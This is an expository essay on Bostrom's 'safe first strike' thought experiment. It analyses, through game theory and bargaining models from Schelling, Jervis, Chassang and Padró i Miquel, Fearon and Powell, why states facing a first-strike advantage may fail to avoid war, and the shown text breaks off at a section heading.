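# The Safe First Strike: Why States Struggle to Ban a Technology That Rewards Acting First

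## The safe first strike scenario

A safe first strike is an attack that destroys a rival's ability to fight back, so the attacker can expect little or no retaliation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this name to a thought experiment in which technology has turned out slightly differently and nuclear powers can carry out such attacks. States in that world face a collective action problem, because all of them would be better off if none attacked, but each has a reason to attack before its rivals do. A ban would serve everyone, but no authority above sovereign states could reliably enforce it.

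In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's ability to fight back before the rival has attacked. A state that starts a nuclear war by bombing its enemy's capital but not its missiles has not made a first strike in this sense. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. If both sides have it, whoever attacks can expect to be destroyed in turn, and that expectation is the core of nuclear deterrence.

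Strategists also distinguish preemptive strikes from preventive ones. A state strikes preemptively because it believes its rival is about to attack. It strikes preventively to stop the rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival is doing nothing threatening now. Bostrom writes of preemptive strikes without distinguishing them from preventive ones, but a safe first strike could serve either purpose. A government that can disarm its rival today might fear an imminent attack, or it might fear that the rival will be able to disarm it in five years.

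### What the scenario takes away

By 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union held more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them, according to *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe's shorter restatement of the argument. Many strategists think the standoff became fairly stable in the mid-1960s, when both sides had acquired a reasonably secure second-strike capability. According to Bostrom, earlier American war plans show a much stronger inclination to strike first in a crisis. Missile submarines did most to reduce that inclination, because strategists thought it practically impossible to destroy a whole submarine fleet in an opening attack. The alternatives had drawbacks. Bombers on constant airborne patrol were expensive and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. Hardened missile silos protected their owner, but large numbers of them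 threatened the other side with a first strike.

Bostrom then changes some facts about the technology. He first supposes that ballistic missile submarines are easy to track. In the real world, deterrence relies heavily on attackers not knowing where these submarines are. An attacker who could track them could target them like any other weapon.

He also supposes that nuclear weapons are more fragile, so that one detonation destroys other warheads over a much wider radius. Hardening and spreading out one's forces would then no longer protect them. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads. If each warhead can destroy only one other, the attacker must use its whole arsenal to disarm the defender. If each can destroy ten, the attacker needs only 100 and has 900 left to threaten whatever remains.

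Finally, missile launches become very hard to detect. A state with vulnerable missiles can still deter an attack by being ready to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting the incoming ones but before they land. The attacker would then hit empty silos. If the defender can't detect the launch, it learns of the attack only when the warheads explode, and by then it has little left to fire.

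Bostrom writes that under these conditions, the side that struck first would survive "relatively unscathed" while the other would be utterly destroyed. He adds in a note that fallout would reach the attacker's allies and, to some degree, its own territory, and that a worldwide depression would follow. He also observes that Cold War planners largely ignored nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Striking first is therefore safe only compared with being struck, and perhaps only in the attacker's belief. The argument holds even if that belief is wrong, because governments act on what they expect.

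Bostrom says only that, with these changes, a second-strike capability "might have been impossible" to ensure. Bombers already in the air or missiles on moving trucks could survive even if submarines could not. He mentions both as real Cold War measures but doesn't explain how the attacker would deal with them. Bostrom and van der Merwe avoid the difficulty by supposing that some technology lets a state destroy its adversary before the adversary can respond, without specifying how it would work. They also describe a worse variant in which the weapons are easy to hide. Verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement are complying, would then fail, and the rivals could not negotiate a de-escalation.

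### The definition and the world it assumes

The scenario is part of a larger argument by Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, traces an early form of this worry to Bertrand Russell, who told the House of Lords in 1945 that the ruin of the world's cities was a real probability unless the world agreed on a way to abolish war.

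The semi-anarchic default condition has three features, and Bostrom thinks the present world has all of them:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, including acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
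3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from perceived self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The term is broader than "anarchy" in international relations, which usually means the absence of a government over states. Bostrom treats anarchy as a matter of degree and counts both the lack of control over states and states' incomplete control over the people within them. Murder, for example, continues even in well-run countries.

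Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by at most about 15 per cent, and most of that loss was recovered in a few years. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in government. He thinks something like a nuclear holocaust would be bad enough.

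In this framework, a Type-2a vulnerability exists when technology gives powerful actors the ability to devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, they "face incentives to use that ability". The safe first strike is his leading example.

The example may not meet his own threshold. The United States and the Soviet Union each had roughly 5 per cent of the world's population in the 1980s, so the direct deaths from a clean strike that annihilated one of them would have fallen well short of 15 per cent. The example reaches the threshold only if it also includes harm to the rival's allies, economic collapse, climate effects, or a strike less safe than the attacker believed. A strike on China or India today could reach it without any of these. This flaw can probably be repaired, but it points to a tension in the idea, because a cleaner strike does less damage to anyone besides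 its victim.

### Ordinary states and unusual individuals

People who worry that "a single actor could cause mass harm" may mean either of two different things. One is a lone person with unusual motives and easy access to a destructive technology. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability and illustrates it with "easy nukes", an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Only a small fraction of people would want to use such a bomb, whether from ideological hatred, delusion or curiosity, but among billions that could still be hundreds of people, and acting separately they could wreck hundreds of cities.

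The other is a state with ordinary motives and strong incentives. Bostrom argues that it would not be so alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a first strike if only one in a million such actors would choose to. The danger comes when the incentives appeal to actors with ordinary motives, and wanting to prevent an enemy's attack is a very ordinary motive for a government.

A study of prohibition between countries must focus mainly on states, because the remedies for a lone attacker do not work on them. Better domestic policing might catch a person with a homemade bomb, but a government that controls everything within its borders may itself order the strike. Threats usually deter states, though not an attacker who is willing to die, and the safe first strike is dangerous because it removes the threat that has been deterring them.

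Bostrom's other categories are less relevant here. In a Type-2b vulnerability, such as a much worse version of global warming, many weak actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In a Type-0 vulnerability, well-coordinated people use a technology with a hidden risk and destroy themselves by bad luck.

### How strong must the incentive be?

The definition of Type-2a leaves open how strong the incentives must be. For Type-1, Bostrom requires that devastation be "extremely likely". For Type-2a he requires only that powerful actors face incentives, and almost any military capability comes with some incentive to use it. Bostrom and van der Merwe grant that the Cold War superpowers had some reason to strike first in a crisis. Read literally, the definition therefore covers the Cold War, which ended without a nuclear exchange. The sensible fix is to carry over "extremely likely"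 from the hypothesis itself, so that the incentives must be strong enough to make devastation the expected result. Whether the Cold War came close to that standard is disputed. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller put the probability consistently very low.

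A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to strike first could be. Let q be one government's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack if it waits. Let L be the loss from being attacked, and C the loss from attacking first, including fallout, economic damage, retaliation and whatever moral revulsion the leaders feel. Waiting has an expected loss of qL, so attacking looks better once q is greater than C/L. If the rival has a secure second strike, C is nearly as large as L, and only near-certainty of an attack would justify going first. If the strike is safe and C is a tenth of L, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. Each side knows that the other can make the same calculation, which raises its own estimate of q. This is the basis for the claim that mutual fear could start a war that neither side wanted.

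The calculation also shows how much the scenario depends on the relationship between the states. The technology reduces how much a state must fear its rival before it has reason to strike, but if q is zero, the state has no reason to strike, however safe the strike would be. Bostrom acknowledges that the scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. He also considers a harsher variant in which aggression brings gains, for example because new manufacturing methods have made land and raw materials far more valuable. If the gains outweighed C, a state would have reason to attack a rival it did not fear at all.

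### What a thought experiment can establish

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he does not claim that a black ball exists. But he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He claims the concept is useful for revealing important possibilities, but says these must be analyzed further and combined with other considerations before they could settle any policy.

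That claim is modest and fair, and Michael Nielsen (2023) defends it in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on the ground that a question can have value before anyone knows the answer. He also describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise even if governance stays as weak as it is now, and he thinks many people assume this without arguing for it. But he points out that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, since it concerns all possible future technologies. Even an invention that wiped humanity out would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. Bostrom's formulation makes testing harder still because it refers to a world that "sufficiently exits" the semi-anarchic condition. Unless someone fixes in advance how much exit is sufficient, a defender can explain any survival by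 saying that the world had exited far enough.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects that the urn, though it may suit philosophical thought experiments, is a very crude model of the real world because it treats invention as essentially random. He would rather map the space of possible technologies and find the dangerous ones beforehand. The safe first strike gives this objection some force, because no single ball in the scenario is black. Submarine tracking is deadly only in combination with fragile warheads and invisible launches, which fits Nielsen's observation that a technology's destructive power depends on the other technologies around it. The picture of the urn leaves out such combinations, although Bostrom's formal definition covers them by referring to a set of capabilities.

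In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that extreme and unlikely cases are a good guide to policy, because for each one that favours more governance somebody can imagine another that favours less, and nobody knows how to weigh them. He also complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but hardly at all for new dangers. His criticism seems right as a warning against going straight from the scenario to a world authority, though Bostrom says he is not taking that step. Hanson adds that he has seen no data series showing small groups becoming more destructive. This bears on easy nukes but not on the safe first strike, which concerns states, and states have had the means of mass destruction for decades.

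The thought experiment shows that peace between nuclear powers could depend on technical facts that nobody chose, such as how well seawater hides a submarine, and that the danger could grow without any weapon becoming more powerful or any leader more wicked. It cannot show how likely such a change is, or that governments would attack if it came. Bostrom calls it "plausible" that states would fail to avoid war in that situation without effective global governance, and he cites the long record of war as evidence that they have failed at easier problems. He concedes in a note that the record is mixed, since states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But in that case, no country expected to be annihilated if another kept using the chemicals.

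## Game theory: why each state gains by striking first

A government might launch a safe first strike out of fear or for gain. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, these are two different games with different remedies. Inspections and hotlines can help prevent a war that only fear would cause, but not one that a government starts because it expects to gain.

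### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two hostile states must each decide whether to strike or wait, without knowing what the other has decided. Each outcome has a payoff for each government, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that government, counting everything it cares about, now and later. If both wait, each gets 10. If one waits and the other strikes, the one that waited gets −100. If both strike, each gets −50, because each destroys some of the other's weapons before they can be used. The remaining payoff is for striking a rival that waits.

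If that payoff is 12, striking is better whatever the rival does, because it yields 12 rather than 10 if the rival waits and −50 rather than −100 if the rival strikes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments reason this way and strike, so each gets −50 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had waited.

If the payoff for striking a rival that waits is 8 instead, striking is still better when the rival strikes, but waiting is better, by 10 to 8, when the rival waits. This is an assurance game, and it has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. Both sides wait if they both expect peace, and both strike if they both expect war.

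If each government knew for certain that its rival meant to wait, the danger would be over in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma each would still strike to get the payoff of 12. A promise not to attack would not prevent this unless something changed the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than 2 that reliably fell on any attacker.

Bostrom's main version of the safe first strike is an assurance game, because the attacker gains little except relief from its own fear. His harsher variant, in which conquest brings economic rewards, can be a prisoner's dilemma. It might be very hard to tell which game two states were in. It could depend on how much a few leaders want land, how they feel about killing millions of people, or how much they would enjoy a future without their rival. Each government would also have to guess the other's preferences.

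### How much trust waiting requires

In the assurance game, a government should wait only if it trusts its rival enough. Let q again be the chance that the rival strikes. The average payoffs are:

- Waiting: 10(1 − q) − 100q
- Striking: 8(1 − q) − 50q

Waiting is better when q, the probability that the rival attacks, is below 2/52, or about 4 per cent. The government can make two mistakes. Attacking a rival that would have waited lowers its payoff by 2, from 10 to 8. Waiting for a rival that attacks lowers it by 50, from −50 to −100. Since the second loss is 25 times as large as the first, waiting makes sense only if the rival is at least 25 times as likely to wait as to attack.

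Secure retaliation changes these payoffs. Suppose a state that strikes a waiting rival gets −90, because the rival's surviving weapons destroy most of it, and each state gets −95 if both strike. Striking a rival that would have waited now lowers a state's payoff by 100, while waiting when the rival strikes lowers it by only 5, so waiting is better unless q exceeds 100/105, or about 95 per cent.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Secure retaliation |
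|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Strike a waiting rival | 12 | 8 | −90 |
| Both strike | −50 | −50 | −95 |
| Wait while the rival strikes | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Waiting is better if the chance of attack is below | never better | about 4% | about 95% |

The earlier calculation with C and L was simpler because it assumed an attacker would lose the same amount whatever its rival did. Daniel Ellsberg took this approach at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), and called the threshold the "critical risk". With the assurance payoffs, his formula gives 2/110, or a little under 2 per cent. The difference between that and 4 per cent is unimportant compared with the jump to 95 per cent.

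Ellsberg wanted the United States to raise the Soviet Union's critical risk, so that Soviet leaders would strike first only if they were very sure an American attack was coming. He favoured submarines and other forces that could survive an attack without adding much to America's own ability to strike first. He contrasted these with unprotected, slow-reacting missiles at fixed sites in Europe. Soviet forces could easily destroy the missiles in a surprise attack, so the missiles would add little to retaliation, but they would do a lot of damage if America fired first. The Soviet Union would therefore have more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack.

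Secure retaliation removes the reason to strike first in both games, because an unprovoked attack would be ruinous and neither state would need to attack out of fear. The ability to retaliate depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Bostrom's scenario assumes that secure retaliation is impossible, which leaves the two states in one of the first two columns.

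### Schelling's householder and burglar

Schelling (1958) considers whether fear alone could push two rational opponents into war in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper. He starts with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think that the burglar thinks so, and so on. It seems that a slight temptation to shoot could grow with each step until both fire.

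Schelling first tried to write this down as an endless series of probabilities: the chance that the other person wants to shoot, that he thinks I want to, that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. He gave up because each probability was a separate guess, unconnected to the others. A person would run out of time or patience after a few.

He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, whether because of an accident, an irrational leader, or a mistake about what that side wants. Each side knows both chances. He also assumed that if peace is the best outcome for both, both will see this and choose it. He asked whether each side would still choose to wait once these chances were built into the payoffs.

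In his own example, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering a surprise attack −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to wait, but if each has an 80 per cent chance, both choose to attack. If one side's chance is 80 per cent and the other's is 20, the side less likely to attack irrationally chooses to attack to protect itself, and the other, foreseeing this, chooses to attack too.

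The fears did not compound. A 20 per cent danger stayed at 20 per cent, because each side could see that it wasn't enough to make the other strike. Above a critical level (50 per cent in his example), war became certain at once. He got the same all-or-nothing result when the two sides moved in turn, although small chances repeated over many turns could then add up to a large one.

The assurance game with its 4 per cent threshold works the same way. If each state has a 3 per cent chance of attacking by accident, both wait, but at 5 per cent both strike deliberately. The 5 per cent risk also turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Even when the rival intends to wait, striking is worth about 5.1 on average and intending to wait about 4.5, so striking is better whatever the rival intends. Learning that the rival sincerely wants peace therefore no longer gives a state reason to wait.

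Schelling assumed that both sides would choose peace, but conceded that this is doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. Someone might then attack "just to be on the safe side". A safe first strike could easily be such a case, since the payoff for peace (10) is not much higher than the payoff for a successful surprise attack (8).

### How fear can feed on itself

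Schelling did find ways for fear to grow, but each involved a change in how the two sides respond to danger. If the householder shoots out of nervousness instead of calculation, he becomes more likely to shoot as his fear of the burglar grows. The burglar sees this, grows more nervous, and becomes more likely to shoot too, which makes the householder more afraid.

Suppose each side has a basic 1 per cent chance of attacking, and adds to it half of the other side's chance. Their chances settle at 2 per cent each. If each adds four fifths of the other's chance, they settle at 5 per cent, which is enough to make a calculating government strike in the assurance game. If each adds the whole of the other's chance, the chances keep rising until there is a war.

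A government can behave this way without being nervous. Schelling imagined a council whose members vote on whether to attack. Each member needs a different amount of evidence to vote yes, and some may miss the vote. As an enemy attack seems more likely, the chance of a majority for war rises, even though every member behaves consistently.

His most important case is a warning system, which may miss a real bomber or start a war by mistaking a seagull for one. For a given budget, a government can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it thinks an attack has become more likely, it may sensibly demand less evidence before it responds. But that makes an attack by mistake more likely, so its rival has reason to demand less evidence too. Both states become less safe even though each is acting reasonably. Whether this process stabilizes or escalates depends on how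 strongly each reacts to the other.

A government might instead become more cautious about false alarms if its rival has also become harder to surprise, because an attack launched by mistake would achieve less and do the attacker more harm. In Bostrom's scenario nobody can detect a launch, so governments would have to rely on spies, troop movements and speeches instead of radar. They would face the same trade-off between the two errors with that evidence, which would probably be even easier to misinterpret.

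Both sides would often be better off if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive. Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can examine radar equipment, but they can't see how long officers will wait to be sure, or what risks a president will accept in an emergency. Cheating might also not become clear until war had started, when it would be too late to object.

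He therefore preferred to change the technology. Both sides might spend more on warning systems that make fewer errors of either kind, and the richer side might pay for its rival's. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because neither can do business without it. A government might also gain by visibly giving up its ability to surprise its enemy, since the enemy would then have less reason to strike first. He warned that not every improvement in warning systems helps, because some could lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

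### The security dilemma

Schelling mainly studied what happens once the weapons exist. States also decide which weapons to build, and there they face the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. With no government above them, the others can't be sure that its new weapons are only for protection.

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, used the prisoner's dilemma to partly explain when this problem is less severe. States are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, when peace is valuable and mutual conflict is damaging, and when each expects the other to cooperate.

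In the worked example's assurance game, raising the value of peace from 10 to 20 lifts the trust threshold from 4 per cent to about 19 per cent. Reducing the damage to a state struck while waiting, from −100 to −60, lifts it to about 17 per cent. Making a simultaneous war worse, from −50 to −90, also lifts it to about 17 per cent, because a fearful government then saves less by attacking. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the first change removes the incentive to strike a rival that waits, because peace is then worth 20 and a successful strike only 12. With either of the other two changes, striking remains better whatever the rival does.

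Jervis also considered whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. Geography and technology affect both. A safe first strike is close to the worst combination of the two, because the attacker has an overwhelming advantage and the same missile can deter an enemy or disarm it. A government that bought more missiles purely for protection would look just like one preparing to attack.

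It is also easy to misjudge which weapons are defensive. Schelling argued that a weapon able to kill people but unable to damage the other side's forces is "profoundly defensive", because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. A missile shield may give its owner such a reason. Chassang and Padró i Miquel observe that defensive weapons limit retaliation, which can make a surprise attack more tempting. A shield that couldn't stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike.

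### When each side is slightly unsure

Schelling's rational opponents know each other's payoffs exactly. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008; journal version 2010), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied what happens when they don't. In their model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and the first attack starts a war. Each group may have a predatory motive, the gain from attacking a peaceful rival. It may also have a preemptive motive, the loss it avoids by attacking a rival that is attacking too.

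If everyone knows the payoffs, only the predatory motive determines whether peace is possible. In the assurance game, peace is worth 10 and a surprise attack only 8, so peace can last no matter how much a state would lose if it were attacked while waiting.

The economists then let the value of peace vary a little and gave each side its own slightly imperfect reading of it. Suppose each side attacks whenever its reading falls below some cut-off. A government whose reading is exactly at the cut-off doesn't know whether its rival's is slightly higher or lower, so it faces a roughly even chance of attack. If it needs to be 96 per cent sure of peace before it will wait, it will attack. The cut-off was therefore too low, and the same argument applies to a government with a slightly higher reading, and then to the next.

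For two equal sides, the argument stops only when

value of peace > payoff from a surprise attack + (payoff if both strike − payoff from being struck while waiting).

In the assurance game, the right-hand side is 8 + 50 = 58 and peace is worth only 10, so both sides attack immediately. With secure retaliation, the right-hand side is −90 + 5 = −85, and peace lasts easily. Put another way, peace lasts only if the trust threshold is above 50 per cent.

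This result is surprising because neither side wants to attack a peaceful rival and the readings can be as close to perfect as one likes. It is the best formal support for Bostrom's claim that mutual fear could easily start a war. It also means that the assurance game, which looked much more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, may end just as badly when the first strike is safe enough.

Uncertainty also changes the effect of weapons. When everyone knows the payoffs, giving both sides more weapons always helps to keep the peace in this model, because it makes war worse for the attacker. When the payoffs are uncertain, more weapons may not help. Suppose new weapons reduce the payoff from a surprise attack from 8 to 0, from simultaneous war from −50 to −60, and from being struck while waiting from −100 to −150. Attacking a peaceful rival becomes less attractive, but the value that peace must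 exceed rises from 58 to 90. The weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than anyone else, so the added fear of being attacked outweighs the added deterrence.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel use this to explain why nuclear weapons may have helped keep the peace in the Cold War while semi-automatic guns seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They reason that when weapons are extremely destructive, both sides are ruined and it hardly matters who attacks first. This conclusion about nuclear weapons doesn't apply to a safe first strike, which combines nuclear destruction with an enormous advantage for whoever attacks first.

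They also found that unequal rivals may stay at peace where equal ones would fight, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side gains little by attacking first. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make an attack on it unprofitable, and a disarming strike could take those away. A promise of outside intervention can also reduce the fear of being attacked, even if help would come late, though late help seems unlikely to reassure a country that expects to be destroyed within an hour.

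### Governments are not single calculators

One objection is that no government has a table of payoffs or is a single mind. Schelling agreed. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he wrote that a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who is present, whether certain studies are finished, and how forceful particular advisers are. Even an orderly government has no firm plan for every contingency. Ellsberg also warned that a Soviet attack might be impulsive or unauthorized, and that American estimates of Soviet thinking might be badly wrong.

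This objection undermines the exact thresholds, since nobody should believe that a real government would attack at a 5 per cent risk and wait at 3 per cent. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. The worse it is to be struck first compared with striking first, the less fear it takes to make an attack look sensible, and this should hold for a divided cabinet as well as for a dictator. The claim that striking is better whatever the rival does is weaker. It doesn't depend on probabilities, but it holds only if leaders prefer a successful attack to continued peace, and many may not.

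Disorder within governments could make a safe first strike more dangerous, because it means some chance of attack always remains, even when both leaders want peace. Rivals with secure retaliation can tolerate that chance without striking first. According to *Conflicts that leave something to chance*, the remaining danger between them is mostly unintended escalation. But when the threshold for striking first is a 4 per cent chance of being attacked, even a small chance of an accident or a mutiny could give the other side a reason to attack on purpose.

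Disorder and reluctance might also keep the peace. Schelling noted that his model of nervousness allows for someone who shoots when he shouldn't, but not for someone who fails to shoot when he should. A rival that knows about such hesitation has less to fear. Officers might refuse an order to kill millions of people, or a president might doubt the experts who promise that the strike will work. Schelling quotes General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, as saying that America's unwillingness to strike first was a military disadvantage but also helped to prevent a world war. We can't determine from game theory whether hesitation or disorder would matter more.

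This objection probably applies most strongly to Chassang and Padró i Miquel's result for slightly uncertain rivals. That result requires both sides to follow a long chain of reasoning about nearly identical readings, and governments that stopped after a step or two might remain at peace. The researchers' more basic point, that fear of being attacked while waiting can matter even when nobody is tempted by conquest, doesn't require such sophisticated leaders.

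All of these games also allow only two choices, to strike or to wait. Real governments can negotiate, and they would have good reason to, because a war would leave at least one of them far worse off.

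## Bargaining theory: why states may fail to settle instead

A war destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that expect one should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting would. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made their failure to do so the central puzzle about war. He argued that an explanation must show what stops the two sides from settling first, in addition to showing why fighting might look attractive or pointing out that no world government forbids it.

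Suppose two people can divide $100 in any way they agree on, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. Such divisions exist because fighting would waste $40 in total.

Fearon needs three assumptions to show that such a deal always exists. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not prefer an even chance of all or nothing to a certain half share. And it must be possible to divide whatever the two sides are fighting over, or to make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. He thinks all three are usually reasonable, and concludes that rational governments fail to settle mainly because they hide what they know or can't trust each other to keep the deal.

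### How a first-strike advantage removes the deal

Fearon illustrates the problem of trust with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can rely on it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain by punishing whoever breaks it, but that doesn't work here because the betrayed gunslinger would be dead.

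To apply this to states, let the whole of what A and B are disputing be worth 1, and let x be A's share under a settlement. A wins a war with probability p1 if it strikes first and p2 if B strikes first. War costs them cA and cB, measured against the value of winning. The settlement holds only if neither side would do better by attacking:

- A keeps the deal if x is at least p1 − cA.
- B keeps the deal if 1 − x is at least (1 − p2) − cB, which means that x is at most p2 + cB.

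Some share satisfies both conditions only if

p1 − p2 ≤ cA + cB.

Suppose p1 is 0.9, p2 is 0.1 and each side's cost is 0.2. A demands at least 0.7, because it can expect that much from a surprise attack, but B will concede at most 0.3, so no deal holds. If p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.4, A demands at least 0.4 and B will concede up to 0.6, so any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 holds. The table shows each side's payoff when the settlement is an even split, assuming each has an even chance of winning if both attack at once.

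| | Large advantage (0.9 and 0.1) | Small advantage (0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the even split | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attack a rival that keeps it | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Both attack | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Keep it while the rival attacks | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The large advantage produces a prisoner's dilemma, and the small one produces an assurance game. Even with the large advantage, both sides prefer the even split to a war in which both attack. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) emphasizes that when war is costly, there are always agreements that everyone prefers to fighting, but states may be unable to commit to them.

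A first-strike advantage can rule out a deal only if attacking first improves the odds of winning. If it only reduced the attacker's losses, p1 and p2 would be equal and some deal would always hold, though the range of possible deals would be narrower. Fearon also considers weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. These might even help keep the peace, since leaders who care most about survival would fear war more.

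Fearon's condition covers the temptation to attack a peaceful rival, but not the fear that the rival will attack. This omission matters for the safe first strike. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of winning, so they are high when there is little to win, even if the attacker suffers little damage. In Bostrom's main version, where conquest brings no spoils, the costs might be 0.6 for each side. Shares from 0.3 to 0.7 would then hold even if a state had a 0.9 chance of winning by striking first and a 0.1 chance after being struck first, as long as each side trusted the other enough. Fearon thought that two such states would have a problem "easily resolved by communication". That seems too optimistic, given Chassang and Padró i Miquel's finding that slight uncertainty can be enough to start a war between them.

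Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. Fearon found it more plausible that the advantage narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other problems more likely to end in war. This is a good objection to blaming a war on weapons that both sides have had for years, but it is weaker for a sudden invention, because the two sides would not have spent years at peace with it.

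### Promises about future power

One state may also acquire an invention before the other. The state about to fall behind then has a reason to strike preventively, even if it is in no immediate danger.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields benefits worth 1 a year, and both value next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. Holding the whole territory forever is then worth 10. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance from next year on, and each side loses 1 by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 5 to B, since a 60 per cent chance of winning 10 is worth 6, and B loses 1 in the war.

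If B waits, A can offer it the entire benefit this year. But next year a war will be worth only 1 to B, so A can demand 90 per cent of the territory and B will give in. Waiting is worth at most 1.9 to B, so it attacks. Both would have preferred a permanent deal giving B 55 per cent of the territory. That deal would be worth 5.5 to B and 4.5 to A, whereas A can expect only 3 from the war. A can promise this deal today, but next year it will gain by demanding more, and nobody will be able to stop it.

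In Fearon's general version, the rising state's chance of winning goes from a to b, the declining state's cost of war is c, and δ is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's (0.9 in the example). The declining state attacks if

δb − a > c(1 − δ)².

If A's chance had risen only from 40 to 45 per cent, A could have prevented an attack by offering B generous terms in the first year. Making war worse for B does little to deter it. B would still attack if war harmed it by 4 instead of 1, because A could use B's greater fear of war to demand more later. B would do better to wait only if the harm exceeded 5.

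In this model, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. It doesn't expect A to attack, and it understands A's motives perfectly. Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914, whose growing army alarmed Germany and Austria-Hungary. He thinks that even if Russian leaders had wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a bolder Russian policy, and Russia would have drifted into one whatever it first intended.

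A promise not to use a safe first strike would be even harder to believe, because the state receiving it might not survive to respond if the other broke it. The rising state could instead give up some of the source of its new strength, and in the model it may want to, since this could save it from attack. But weapons and strategic territory are sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. A state that gave up half its missiles to calm a rival would also worry about further demands.

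According to Powell, preemptive and preventive wars share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. If a state has a 90% chance of victory when it strikes first and a 10% chance when its rival does, letting the rival strike first lowers its chance by 80 percentage points, perhaps within minutes. Powell also describes a different reason for war, which is that governments may decide that deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying once to eliminate the threat.

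The preventive-war model assumes that A makes all the offers, B can only accept or fight, both know exactly how much power will shift, and a war settles the matter permanently. If B could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting a bad deal, it would have no need to attack now.

### What governments hide

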